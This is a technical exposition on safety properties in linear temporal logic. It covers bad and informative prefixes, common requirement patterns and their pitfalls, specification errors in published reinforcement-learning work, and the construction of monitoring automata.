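Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They used topology, but the idea also works directly with prefixes. Given any property P, define two sets:

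- S contains every trace that has no bad prefix for P.
- L contains every trace in P and every trace outside S.

A trace in P has no bad prefix, so P lies inside S. L consists of P and all traces outside S, so a trace in both S and L must be in P. The intersection of S and L is therefore exactly P.

S is a safety property. Any trace outside S has a prefix x that is bad for P. Every continuation of x also has x as a prefix, so it is outside S too, and x is therefore a bad prefix for S.

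L is a liveness property because every finite trace x has a continuation in L. If x is not bad for P, some continuation is in P and hence in L. If x is bad for P, every continuation is outside S and hence in L.

For the emergency stop, S is stopped W reset, which forbids moving before the reset but allows an endless wait. The natural liveness part is F reset, and together they give

stopped U reset = (stopped W reset) ∧ F reset.

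The construction above gives a slightly weaker liveness part, "the reset eventually comes, or the robot moves before any reset". Adding S excludes the early movement, so both versions give the same result and the decomposition is not unique.

In the topological version, two traces are close if they agree for a long time. Amjad and colleagues use the distance 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of label sets before the first difference. Safety properties are then the closed sets. A set P is closed if it contains every trace that its members come arbitrarily close to. Liveness properties are the dense sets, which have a member arbitrarily close to every trace. Amjad and colleagues also prove the theorem another way and have checked their proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

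The safety part S in the theorem may forbid nothing. If P is a liveness property, no trace has a bad prefix, so S contains every trace.

A second theorem in the same paper shows that the form in which someone writes a requirement can hide its bad prefixes. If there are at least two possible states, every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties. Writing ∨ for "or", we can express "never collide" as the conjunction of

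- (G ¬collision) ∨ (F G fast), and
- (G ¬collision) ∨ (F G ¬fast).

Two formulas without bad prefixes can have a conjunction with one, as (G ¬collision) ∨ (F G fast) and (G ¬collision) ∨ (F G ¬fast) show. F G fast means that from some point on, fast is always true, and F G ¬fast means that from some point on, it is always false. Either could still hold after any finite trace, so neither formula has a bad prefix. But F G fast and F G ¬fast cannot both hold on one trace, so the two formulas together require G ¬collision. A designer who monitored the formulas separately would never receive an alarm, even after a crash, so a monitor has to check the conjunction as one property.

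### Cases that are easy to misjudge

The table classifies some requirements by their finite evidence. The prefixes it lists are examples of the shortest ones.

| Requirement | A minimal bad prefix | A minimal good prefix | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| X fast | ∅, ∅ | ∅, {fast} | safety and co-safety |
| G (request → F answer) | none | none | liveness |
| G (request → (answer ∨ X answer ∨ X X answer)) | {request}, ∅, ∅ | none | safety |
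| stopped U reset | ∅ | {reset} | co-safety |
| stopped W reset | ∅ | {reset} | safety |
| (G manual) ∨ (G ¬manual) | {manual}, ∅ | none | safety |

#### Requests and deadlines

G (request → F answer) begins with G, like "never collide", but no finite trace can determine whether it holds. Amjad and colleagues show that after any finite trace, the future might contain nothing but unanswered requests, which violates the formula, or an answer at every step, which satisfies it. They conclude that no monitor will ever be useful for this property.

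Adding any fixed deadline to the requirement that requests be answered makes it a safety property. For example, if the answer must come at the same step as the request or within the next two, then a prefix that contains a request but no answer in those three steps is a bad prefix. A violation can be detected only when the deadline expires, which is 100 seconds after the request if the limit is 1,000 steps and the agent takes ten steps a second. F answer allows any finite delay, so it is the union of infinitely many deadline requirements, and this union is not a safety property even though each requirement in it is.

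The distinction matters for duties to help people. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a delivery robot that crosses a narrow bridge, where people can fall into the water. It treats "do not push anyone off" as a constraint for safe reinforcement learning to enforce, and rescuing people as a task for the agent to learn. "Everyone who falls in is eventually rescued" has no bad prefix. But people in this scenario drown after a short time, so a designer could set a deadline for the rescue or write G ¬drowned. Both are safety properties. The deadline has the advantage that a bad prefix can occur while the person is still alive.

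Sometimes another requirement imposes a deadline indirectly. Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011), in *Reactive Safety*, give the example of a coffee machine with two rules:

- After a press of the coffee button, the machine must signal a failure at the next step or eventually brew: G (coffee → X (failure ∨ F brewing)).
- After a press of the emergency button, it must never brew again: G (emergency → X G ¬brewing).

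Together these rules do not form a safety property, because a machine that postpones brewing forever breaks them without producing a bad prefix. However, the user may press the emergency button while the machine is postponing brewing, and the machine then cannot obey both rules. Ehlers and Finkbeiner call such a requirement reactive safety. Every machine that fails it has some finite run after which no machine could guarantee the requirement whatever inputs follow.

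They conclude that the machine has to answer every request with an immediate failure signal. This seems too strict under their own timing, in which the machine produces its output at each step before it reads the buttons. If nobody has pressed the emergency button so far, the machine can brew at the next step and keep both rules. On either reading, the machine has to respond within one step, rather than just eventually.

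#### U and W

stopped U reset and stopped W reset have exactly the same bad prefixes: finite traces in which neither label holds at some step and no reset came earlier. They differ on a single violating trace, the one in which the robot stands still for ever and nobody resets it. That trace violates the U version without a bad prefix, so the U version is not a safety property. It is still what Kupferman and Gal Vardi call counterable, which means that it has at least one bad prefix.

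In *Spanning the Spectrum from Safety to Liveness*, Faran and Kupferman (2016) measure how close a property is to being a safety property. Their safety level is the fraction of violating traces that have a bad prefix. If stopped and reset are each true with probability one half at every step, an endless wait has probability 0, so stopped U reset has safety level 1, the same as a safety property. In practice, though, an endless wait may be the most likely failure, since an operator can forget the robot. The W version is usually the better requirement for the robot because it does not hold the robot responsible for what the operator does.

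#### Requirements about change

Kupferman and Vardi give the example {0^ω, 1^ω}, which accepts only two traces, 0 repeated forever and 1 repeated forever. Every other trace contains 01 or 10, and the part up to and including that pair is a bad prefix, so this is a safety property. The requirement that a robot stay in the mode it starts in, manual or automatic, has this form. It is not an invariant, because each mode is acceptable on its own and a checker has to remember the earlier mode to detect a change.

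The opposite requirement, that a value must change at every step, is a safety property under Alpern and Schneider's definition, because two equal values in a row form a bad prefix, but not under Lamport's formal definition, which assumes that repeating a state doesn't affect whether a trace is acceptable. Lamport's assumption is appealing in practice because if a designer starts checking a robot three times as often, many states will repeat, and a requirement about "the next step" can change its meaning.

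### Informative prefixes

A bad prefix proves that a violation has occurred, but a person reading it may not see why. Kupferman and Vardi illustrate the problem with G (p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)), which requires p at every step unless q is both true and false at the next one. That exception is impossible, so the formula is equivalent to G p, and a single step without p is already a bad prefix. To understand the violation, the reader has to notice that the exception can never apply, which is easy here but may be hard in a longer formula.

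They call a finite trace informative if it contains everything needed to show that the formula is false. The test starts with the negated formula as an obligation at the first step and works forwards:

- A label or negated label must match the current label set.
- φ ∧ ψ creates both obligations, and φ ∨ ψ creates one of them.
- X φ creates the obligation φ at the next step.
- F φ requires φ now or passes F φ on to the next step.
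- G φ requires φ now and also passes G φ on to the next step.

The trace is informative if some way of making these choices leaves no obligation after the trace's last step. A program can check this in time proportional to the trace's length times the formula's length.

For "never collide", the initial obligation is F collision. On the crash run, this obligation carries over from position 0 to position 4, where the collision discharges it, so the minimal bad prefix is informative. For the formula with the impossible exception, the initial obligation is F (¬p ∧ (X ¬q ∨ X q)). A step without p satisfies ¬p but leaves "q or not q" for the next step. Any next step satisfies this, so the trace becomes informative one step after it becomes bad.

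Kupferman and Vardi sort safety formulas into three classes:

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionally safe | Every bad prefix is informative | G p |
| Accidentally safe | Some bad prefixes are not informative, but every violating trace has an informative one | G (p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)) |
| Pathologically safe | Some violating trace has no informative bad prefix | [G (q ∨ F G p) ∧ G (r ∨ F G ¬p)] ∨ G q ∨ G r |

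The classes apply to formulas rather than properties, so two formulas that allow exactly the same traces, such as G p and G (p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)), can belong to different classes.

If a simulator ends the episode on impact, a tool that checks only for informative prefixes can miss a crash that violates an accidentally safe formula. If p stands for ¬collision, the trace becomes bad at the collision, but the episode ends before the extra step that would make it informative. The tool would have to repeat the last label set to detect the crash.

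Kupferman and Vardi do not expect to see accidentally safe formulas often, because they contain redundancy. Conflicting rules could make them more common than that suggests. Take a door controller with two rules:

- After a fire alarm, the door stays open from the next step on: G (¬fire ∨ X G open).
- After an intruder alarm, it stays closed from the next step on: G (¬intruder ∨ X G ¬open).

Each rule is reasonable, and two people might write them independently. Once both alarms have sounded, no continuation can satisfy both rules, so the trace so far is a bad prefix. It becomes informative one step later, when the door is either open or closed and breaks one of the rules. This conjunction has the same form as another of Kupferman and Vardi's examples of accidental safety. The bad prefix results from a conflict in the specification, not from a fault in the controller.

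In the table's pathologically safe example, F G p and F G ¬p cannot both be true, so the part in square brackets can hold only if q always holds or r always holds. The whole formula is therefore equivalent to G q ∨ G r, and a trace is bad once q and r have each failed at some step. But the negated formula contains obligations such as G F ¬p, which requires p to be false infinitely often. This obligation carries over from each step to the next, so no finite trace can fulfil it. For the same reason, the two liveness formulas whose conjunction means "never collide" form a pathologically safe formula, although the equivalent G ¬collision is intentionally safe.

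When a formula is pathologically safe, Kupferman and Vardi recommend telling the user that it is needlessly complicated. A program can detect such formulas, but the task is PSPACE-complete, so all known methods can take exponential time on long formulas. Designers can avoid the problem by applying negation only to labels and building the rest of the formula with only "and", "or", X, G and W. One of Kupferman and Vardi's theorems implies that every formula written this way is intentionally or accidentally safe.

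## Writing safety requirements as formulas

A requirement usually starts as an English sentence, and a designer has to find a formula whose bad prefixes match what the sentence forbids. Many safety requirements follow one of a few patterns:

| Pattern | English sentence | Formula | A shortest bad prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Never collide. | G ¬collision | {collision} |
| Conditional invariant | Never go fast near a person. | G (person → ¬fast) | {person, fast} |
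| Next-step duty | Sound the horn one step after a warning. | G (warning → X horn) | {warning}, ∅ |
| Precedence | Do not enter before the light turns green. | ¬enter W green | {enter} |
| Response within k steps | Answer each request within k steps. | G (request → F≤k answer) | {request}, then ∅ k times |
| Permanent ban | After a lockdown, never enter again. | G (lockdown → X G ¬enter) | {lockdown}, {enter} |
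| Minimum duration | Do not close the valve within three seconds of opening it. | G ((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)) | {close}, {open}, {close} |

Here F≤k answer is short for answer ∨ X answer ∨ … ∨ Xᵏ answer, where Xᵏ stands for k copies of X.

The precedence formula has no outer G, so it applies only once, from the start of the run. After the first green light, the robot may enter at any time, even if the light has turned red again. The longer formula G (red → (¬enter W green)) applies the rule to every red phase.

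The X in the permanent ban permits an entry in the same step as the lockdown. Without the X, the formula is G (lockdown → G ¬enter), which forbids that entry. English sentences rarely make clear whether the ban covers that step, and this ambiguity causes trouble in two of the examples below.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, by Alechina and Logan, uses a valve rule from a 2018 example in which an agent controls the water level in a tank. Frequent switching wears out the valve, although closing it early may save energy. In the formula, open and close describe the valve's position, and each step lasts one second. If the valve is closed at step 0 and open at step 1, it must also be open at steps 2 and 3. It can close at step 4 at the earliest, so it stays open for at least three seconds. At ten steps a second, the same formula would keep it open for only 0.3 seconds, and the designer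 would need 29 terms on the right of the arrow instead of two to keep the three-second minimum.

### A syntactic test for safety

For formulas outside the table, a designer can often confirm safety from the syntax alone. The designer first replaces every φ → ψ with ¬φ ∨ ψ, then pushes negations inwards until they apply only to labels, using equivalences such as ¬G φ = F ¬φ and ¬F φ = G ¬φ. If the only temporal operators left are X, G and W, the formula is a safety property.

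The test also allows the release operator R, which some papers write as V. The formula φ R ψ means that ψ holds up to and including the first step at which φ holds, or forever if φ never does. For example, reset R stopped requires a robot to stay still up to and including the step at which the reset occurs, whereas stopped W reset requires this only before that step.

The test works because a failure of any of these operators comes down to finitely many failures of its parts. Suppose that each part of a formula has a bad prefix whenever it fails:

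- If φ ∨ ψ fails, both parts fail, and the longer of their bad prefixes is bad for the whole formula.
- If G φ fails, φ fails at some position i. The first i label sets, followed by a bad prefix for φ from there, are bad for G φ.
- If φ W ψ fails, φ fails at some position k, and ψ fails at every position from 0 to k. These k + 2 failures each have a bad prefix, and the one that ends last is bad for the whole formula.

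F φ fails only when φ fails at every position. That makes infinitely many failures, so there may be no last bad prefix.

Alechina and Logan define safety LTL more narrowly, with X and G as the only temporal operators, and call this definition equivalent to the one based on bad prefixes. They give an intuition for the equivalence but no proof, and only one direction holds. Every formula in their fragment is a safety property, but the fragment cannot express the precedence pattern, which is also a safety property. By a long-established result, X, F and G together cannot define U. They therefore cannot define W either, because φ U ψ is equivalent to (φ W ψ) ∧ F ψ. A tool that accepted only X and G would reject ¬enter W green, even though a single label set can violate it.

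Even with W and R, a formula that fails the syntactic test may express a safety property. For example, stopped U (reset ∨ G stopped) contains U but allows exactly the same traces as stopped W reset. Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula expresses a safety property is PSPACE-complete, a result that Kupferman and Vardi credit to Sistla. The syntactic test needs only one pass over the rewritten formula, so it makes sense to try it first.

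A safety formula can also be defined as G φ, where φ refers only to the present and the past. Kupferman and Vardi cite this definition from Manna and Pnueli and note that it is equivalent to the definition by bad prefixes. The examples here need only two past operators. Y φ means that φ held at the previous step, and Y φ is always false at the first step. O φ means that φ holds now or held at some earlier step.

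| Future form | Past form |
|---|---|
| ¬enter W green | G (enter → O green) |
| G (warning → X horn) | G (Y warning → horn) |
| G (lockdown → X G ¬enter) | G (enter → ¬Y O lockdown) |
| G (request → F≤2 answer) | G ¬(YY (request ∧ ¬answer) ∧ Y ¬answer ∧ ¬answer) |

The equivalence is plausible because a trace satisfies a safety property exactly when, at every step, the record so far is not a bad prefix. That condition already has the form "always, something about the past". The past form also shows which step violates the property. In the first row, that step is the entry, which is a violation because the green light is missing.

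### The alarm formula

Suppose an operator can sound an alarm, after which the track robot must stand still until someone resets it. A natural translation is

G (alarm → (stopped W reset)),

where stopped is true when the speed is 0. The formula passes the syntactic test, but it is a poor requirement for a robot that needs time to brake.

On the six-cell track, the robot reaches speed 3 only when it has no cells left, so this example uses a track with nine cells. The robot accelerates to speed 3, the alarm sounds, and the robot brakes as hard as it can.

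| Position | State | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (9,0) | {stopped} |
| 1 | (8,1) | ∅ |
| 2 | (6,2) | ∅ |
| 3 | (3,3) | {fast, alarm} |
| 4 | (1,2) | ∅ |
| 5 | (0,1) | ∅ |
| 6 and later | (0,0) | {stopped} |

The robot does everything right, but its trace violates the formula at position 3. W starts at the same step as the alarm, so the robot must already be still when the alarm sounds. Otherwise, the alarm completes a bad prefix before the robot can react. The same happens at speeds 1 and 2. If the alarm can sound at any step, only a robot that never moves is guaranteed to satisfy the formula.

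Braking from speed 3 takes three steps, so the designer can write

G (alarm → XXX (stopped W reset)).

The run in the table satisfies this version, and a shortest bad prefix is now {alarm}, ∅, ∅, ∅. But allowing three steps also lets a robot at speed 1 accelerate to 2 after the alarm, provided that it then slows to 1 and 0. To prevent this, the designer can introduce a label "faster", true when the speed has just increased, and add G (alarm → X (¬faster W reset)).

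The new formula also ignores early resets. If the operator resets the alarm one step after it sounds, the robot still has to stop two steps later and wait for another reset. A nested version avoids this:

G (alarm → (reset ∨ X (reset ∨ X (reset ∨ X (stopped W reset))))).

The number of X's depends on the robot's maximum speed and brakes. If an engineer raises the maximum speed to 5 without improving the brakes, three steps are no longer enough, and the formula is again impossible to satisfy. A designer therefore needs to know the environment to choose a sensible formula.

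### Two formulas for Seaquest

The question of which step a formula applies to also arises in published work. *RECREG* includes two safety properties for Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. In English, the first property is that the submarine surfaces only with a diver on board, never runs out of oxygen and avoids being hit. The formula is

G ((surface ∧ X ¬surface) → G (surface → diver)) ∧ G ¬out-of-oxygen ∧ G ¬hit.

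The condition surface ∧ X ¬surface is true at the last step before the submarine dives. It is presumably meant to exempt the start of the game, when the submarine is at the surface and has had no chance to collect a diver. But the inner G includes the current step, when the submarine is still at the surface, so the formula requires a diver on board before the submarine dives.

One simple repair is to put X before the inner G, so that the rule starts one step later. Another is to check only the moment of arrival, with G ((¬surface ∧ X surface) → X diver). The table compares all three versions on short traces without hits or oxygen shortages.

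| Trace so far | As printed | X before the inner G | Arrival only |
|---|---|---|---|
| {surface}, {surface} | not bad | not bad | not bad |
| {surface}, ∅ | bad | not bad | not bad |
| {surface}, ∅, {surface} | bad | bad | bad |
| {surface}, ∅, {surface, diver} | bad | not bad | not bad |
| {surface}, ∅, {surface, diver}, {surface} | bad | bad | not bad |

The second row shows that a submarine that dives without a diver violates the printed formula at once, which answers the question about the inner G. If the game takes the diver off while the submarine is still at the surface, as in the last row, even the version with X penalises a successful rescue, and the arrival version fits the English sentence best.

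The paper's appendix lists five states for this property's automaton but not its transitions. The printed formula needs exactly five:

- underwater, with no dive from the surface so far;
- at the surface with a diver, before any dive;
- at the surface without a diver, before any dive;
- after a permitted dive;
- violation.

With X added, it no longer matters whether a diver is on board before the first dive, so the two surface states merge and four remain. The arrival version needs three. The experiments seem to have used the formula as printed, since the reported count is five, but a tool that added a spare start state to the four-state automaton would also report five.

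The second property is G (diver → F≤30 surface). According to the paper, the submarine must return to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Each agent step covers four game frames, so at the console's 60 frames a second the deadline is about two seconds. One of the shortest bad prefixes is {diver} followed by 30 empty sets, 31 label sets in total. Picking up another diver before surfacing does not extend the first deadline. One visit to the surface meets every pending deadline, so a checker has to track only the earliest.

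The main text gives this automaton 31 states and the appendix 32. The appendix is right for the formula as printed, which needs one state with no obligation, 30 to count the steps left, and one for the violation. Leaving out the violation state would give 31, as would a deadline of 29 steps. The submarine can also satisfy this property by never picking up a diver.

### Errors by people and language models

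People who have studied LTL often misjudge which step a formula applies to. The research for *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after two of the team attended a robotics talk whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The team ran four rounds of surveys over two years. In the first, 90 students wrote and answered translation questions, and the team used the results to identify likely misconceptions. The later rounds tested for these misconceptions in 57 students, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

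Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula. The questions were about a panel of three coloured lights or, in the last round, a robotic locomotive.

| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English: wrong answers | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula: wrong answers | 47% | 28% | 47% |
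| Judging a trace: answers showing a misconception | 12% | 3% | 14% |

Writing formulas, the task that matters most for a safety requirement, produced the most errors. Ambiguous questions arguably caused some of them. In the 2021 student round, 18 of the 285 formulas were correct under a reasonable but unintended reading of the question, and counting them as correct would lower the error rate to about 41%. Participants could check a formula's syntax but were not supposed to use a tool to test its meaning, and such a test might have caught some mistakes. The error rate for researchers is based on only 58 answers, two per person, and all the students took the same course at one university.

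The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out a G, either at the front or around a part of the formula. This is serious for a safety requirement because dropping the G from G(warning → X horn), for example, makes it apply only to the first step, so the trace ∅, {warning}, ∅ is no longer bad.

Participants also applied the right side of an "and" or an arrow to the next step instead of the current one. A designer who makes this mistake would think the original alarm formula gives the robot a step to react.

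When reading formulas, half of the students in 2021 and 9 of the 11 in 2022 confused U with W, forgetting that U requires its right side to be true eventually. In a specification, writing U instead of W can turn a safety requirement into one that some traces violate without a bad prefix.

Some people added unnecessary operators, such as the G in (G red) U ¬red for a light that stays on until it goes off. Greenman and colleagues describe this formula as unsatisfiable, which is almost right. Under the usual definition of U, it holds exactly when the light is off at the first step.

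The formula for one grid-world rule in *RECREG* is missing a G and refers to the wrong step. The rule is that an agent that reaches a cell marked B must stay there for one more step. The printed formula is (¬B ∧ X B) → X B, which every trace satisfies because the right side repeats part of the left. The intended formula is probably G ((¬B ∧ X B) → XX B), whose automaton needs four states. The paper lists four states, whereas the printed formula needs only one, so the mistake is more likely to be in the text than in the experiments.

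Designers can also ask a language model to translate a requirement into a formula. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe plans for agents built on language models. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations had the right meaning. The review describes the typical output as syntactically valid but semantically wrong, so a parser would miss most of the errors.

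That benchmark used the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), not LTL. Describing a planning problem in PDDL, including the preconditions and effects of every action, is a larger job than writing one safety rule. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about how often models mistranslate a sentence such as "never enter before the light turns green". Dantas and colleagues also give seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, because each is based on one or two studies in narrow domains.

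Short traces are a good way to check a formula, whoever wrote it. In the study by Greenman and colleagues, participants judged traces much more reliably than they wrote formulas, so a designer can write down a few acceptable and unacceptable traces before seeing the formula, then check whether the formula classifies them the same way. If two people, or a person and a model, produce different formulas, a program can search for the shortest trace that one formula accepts and the other rejects. With two labels there are only 64 traces of length three. For the printed Seaquest formula and the version with X, the search would find the trace {surface}, ∅, and anyone who knows the game could decide whether an empty submarine may dive.

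### Satisfying a formula by doing nothing

A useless agent can still satisfy a correct formula. A track robot that never leaves (6,0) satisfies G ¬collision with certainty. It also satisfies the alarm formula, since it is always stopped. Most safety requirements forbid actions rather than demand them, so inaction is often the easiest way to comply.

Training can produce such agents. One of the environments in *RECREG* is a media stream whose buffer must never run empty. At each of 40 steps, the agent fills the buffer quickly or slowly, and it loses one point whenever it chooses "fast". Safe Exploration Mask, one of the comparison methods, learned to choose "fast" every time, which gave it a safety probability of 1.000 and a return of −40, the lowest possible. In another experiment, a change to the penalty signal made a learner settle on the safest available policy, which earned no reward.

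The usual remedy is to add a separate task objective. *RECREG* looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose safety probability is at least 1 − ε, where the designer chooses ε. Suppose the track robot earns a point for each cell it covers. Standing still earns nothing, and the careful policy from the first section earns four points. Choosing speeds 1, 2, 2, 1 and 0 earns six points and leaves the robot at rest against the wall without a collision. All three policies satisfy G ¬collision, and the last earns the most reward.

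Adding the task to the formula, as in (G ¬collision) ∧ F delivered, gives a safety property only if the delivery has a deadline. With a deadline, though, a robot that cannot arrive on time without hitting someone must violate the formula either way, and the formula gives no reason to prefer a late delivery to a collision. If the task is in the reward instead, a late delivery lowers the reward but does not violate the ban on collisions.

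A conditional rule such as G (alarm → XXX (stopped W reset)) holds on every run in which no alarm sounds. A thousand such test runs provide no evidence that the robot stops after an alarm. Testers therefore need to record how often the left side of the arrow was true, and sound the alarm themselves if necessary.

### What a formula over single traces cannot express

LTL can express more than people sometimes think. In the first two rounds of the survey by Greenman and colleagues, respondents answered seven times that an English sentence was impossible to express in LTL, and they were wrong each time. But some safety requirements cannot be expressed by any formula that accepts or rejects one trace at a time.

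The formula G ¬collision does not distinguish violations by severity. A robot that grazes a wall violates it, as does one that hits a person at full speed or one that collides a hundred times. Adding labels helps only in part. A designer can write G ¬collision and G ¬severe_collision as separate requirements, but the formulas do not rank the two kinds of harm for an agent that can avoid only one. The ranking has to come from something else, such as a penalty for each label or an order of priority among the formulas.

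Such a formula also cannot express a limit on probability, such as "at most 1% of runs contain a collision", because the limit applies to a policy, not to a single trace. *RECREG* therefore keeps the probability outside the formula. Its two bridge-crossing environments both use G ¬lava, but one requires a safety probability of 0.95 and the other 0.99. Some logics, such as probabilistic computation tree logic, include probability in their formulas, which describe the whole system rather than one trace.

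Requirements that compare runs are harder still to write as formulas. Suppose a robot must drive the same way whether or not an inspector is present. A robot that always drives slowly may produce trace A, which shows slow driving with an inspector present. A robot that always drives fast may produce trace B, which shows fast driving without one. Both robots meet the requirement, so a formula for it would have to accept both traces. But the formula would then also accept a robot that drives slowly when an inspector is present and fast otherwise, which the requirement forbids. Computer scientists call requirements on sets of traces hyperproperties. A tester has to compare at least two runs to check this one, because neither A nor B is a violation by itself.

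## Building an automaton that recognises bad prefixes

A formula such as G ¬collision describes infinite traces, but a program that monitors an agent receives one label set at a time. To recognise a bad prefix, the program needs a rule for what to store between steps, which a bad-prefix automaton provides. The automaton has a finite set of states, a start state, and a table that gives the next state for every state and label set. Some states are accepting, and the automaton is in one of them exactly when the trace so far is a bad prefix. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the agent and reports a violation when the automaton reaches an accepting state.

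### Two small automata

For G ¬collision, the automaton only has to remember whether a collision has occurred. It starts in "safe", and "violated" is its accepting state.

| State | Next state if collision is absent | Next state if collision is present |
|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | violated |
| violated | violated | violated |

On the crash run, the automaton stays in "safe" for the first four label sets and moves to "violated" on the fifth. On the braking run, it never leaves "safe".

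The automaton for the alarm formula G (alarm → (stopped W reset)) needs a third state, because whether the robot may move depends on whether an alarm is still in force. The automaton starts in "idle" and moves to "waiting" when an alarm sounds while the robot is stopped.

| Label set | Next state from idle | Next state from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | idle | violated |
| {stopped} | idle | waiting |
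| {reset} | idle | idle |
| {stopped, reset} | idle | idle |
| {alarm} | violated | violated |
| {alarm, stopped} | waiting | waiting |
| {alarm, reset} | idle | idle |
| {alarm, stopped, reset} | idle | idle |

From "violated", every label set leads back to "violated". Suppose the track robot waits out one alarm correctly and then moves too early after a second one:

| Position | Robot | Labels | State after reading them |
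|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (6,0) | {stopped} | idle |
| 1 | (6,0) | {alarm, stopped} | waiting |
| 2 | (6,0) | {stopped} | waiting |
| 3 | (6,0) | {stopped, reset} | idle |
| 4 | (5,1) | ∅ | idle |
| 5 | (5,0) | {stopped} | idle |
| 6 | (5,0) | {alarm, stopped} | waiting |
| 7 | (4,1) | ∅ | violated |

The robot moves at positions 4 and 7 with the same empty label set, but only the move at position 7 is a violation. The automaton distinguishes the two moves because it is in a different state at each position.

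### Rewriting the formula after each step

Formula progression produces such tables mechanically, whereas writing them by hand is error-prone. After reading each label set, a program rewrites the formula into one that the rest of the trace must satisfy. If the result is false, the trace so far is a bad prefix. The rules below follow the transition rules that Kupferman and Vardi use to turn formulas into automata.

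| Formula | What remains after label set A |
|---|---|
| a (a label) | true if a ∈ A, otherwise false |
| ¬φ | the negation of what remains of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | what remains of φ, and what remains of ψ |
| φ ∨ ψ | what remains of φ, or what remains of ψ |
| X φ | φ |
| G φ | what remains of φ, and G φ |
| F φ | what remains of φ, or F φ |
| φ W ψ | what remains of ψ, or else what remains of φ together with φ W ψ |

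The rule for U has the same form as the rule for W. For the alarm formula, let φ be the whole formula and w the subformula stopped W reset. The program first rewrites the implication as a disjunction, so φ becomes G (¬alarm ∨ w).

1. At the start, the formula is φ.
2. After {stopped}, ¬alarm becomes true, so nothing remains of the part inside G. The result is φ again.
3. After {alarm, stopped}, ¬alarm becomes false, so w has to hold. There is no reset yet and the robot is still, so w remains. The result is w ∧ φ.
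4. After {stopped}, both parts remain, and the result is again w ∧ φ.
5. After ∅, there is neither a reset nor a stationary robot, so w becomes false and the whole formula with it. The program reports a violation.

After simplification, only three formulas appear: φ, w ∧ φ and false. These are the states idle, waiting and violated, so a program can build the automaton by applying every label set to every formula it reaches until no new formulas appear.

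This depends on simplifying after each step. Otherwise, a second alarm during the wait gives w ∧ w ∧ φ, a third adds another w, and the formula keeps growing. Amjad and colleagues report that simplification keeps most formulas manageable in practice, although some still grow exponentially.

Simplification also affects when the program detects a violation. Once both alarms have sounded in the door controller with conflicting alarm rules, the remaining formula is G open ∧ G ¬open, which no trace can satisfy. A simplifier that applies only the rules for "and", "or" and "not" treats the two halves as unrelated, so it detects the contradiction one step late.

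Amjad and colleagues prove, and check in Isabelle/HOL, that a finite trace is a bad prefix exactly when no trace satisfies the formula that remains after reading it. The theorem concerns the meaning of the remaining formula and does not specify how a program should recognise that it is unsatisfiable. A complete test exists but is slow, so a real monitor may use a faster, incomplete one and report some violations late.

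Such proofs are worth checking by machine. *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) corrected errors in the original correctness proofs for progression in mission-time LTL, a variant whose temporal operators have time limits. It also produced a verified program that users can export to four programming languages.

### The general construction

The standard construction goes through a Büchi automaton, which reads infinite traces. A Büchi automaton can be nondeterministic, meaning that one state and label set may allow several next states, or none. It accepts a trace if at least one of its possible runs visits accepting states infinitely often. The construction has four steps:

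1. Translate the formula into a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it.
2. Remove every state from which the automaton accepts no infinite trace.
3. Build a deterministic automaton whose states are sets of the remaining Büchi states. After each label set, its state is the set of all Büchi states that a run could have reached. This is the subset construction.
4. Make the empty set the accepting state.

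If the set is not empty after some finite trace, it contains a state from which the Büchi automaton accepts some continuation. The trace followed by that continuation satisfies the formula, so the trace is not a bad prefix. If the set is empty, no run can continue, so no extension of the trace satisfies the formula.

Take the requirement that a robot stay in the mode it starts in, (G manual) ∨ (G ¬manual). Its Büchi automaton has two start states: M, which allows only steps with manual, and N, which allows only steps without it. The subset construction gives:

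| Current set | After {manual} | After ∅ |
|---|---|---|
| {M, N} | {M} | {N} |
| {M} | {M} | empty |
| {N} | empty | {N} |
| empty | empty | empty |

The first label set determines the mode, and the first change of mode empties the set.

Step 2 matters most for formulas whose bad prefixes are not obvious. An earlier example expressed "never collide" as the conjunction of (G ¬collision) ∨ (F G fast) and (G ¬collision) ∨ (F G ¬fast). After a collision, the Büchi automaton can stay forever, whatever label sets it reads, in a state that requires fast to become permanently true and permanently false. If the designer skips step 2, the set of states therefore never becomes empty and the monitor never reports the crash.

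The first step, translating the formula into a Büchi automaton, can also introduce errors. *Construction of Büchi Automata for LTL Model Checking Verified in Isabelle/HOL*, by Schimpf, Merz and Smaus, gives a translation with a machine-checked proof.

### How large the automaton can get

Two steps of the construction can each cause an exponential increase in size. A formula of length n may need a Büchi automaton with 2^O(n) states, where O(n) means at most a constant times n. The subset construction can then produce a state for every set of those states, giving 2^(2^O(n)) states. Kupferman and Vardi show that this doubly exponential size is sometimes unavoidable.

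Their proof uses strings of symbols, but the same idea applies to a robot that sends security codes of k bits. After it receives a signal, the robot must send a code that it has not sent before. If it has already used all 2^k codes when the signal arrives, it cannot comply, and the trace so far is a bad prefix. To recognise this, an automaton has to record which codes the robot has used. The formula's length grows only with k², but there are 2^(2^k) possible sets of used codes, which is 256 for three-bit codes and about 4.3 billion for five-bit codes.

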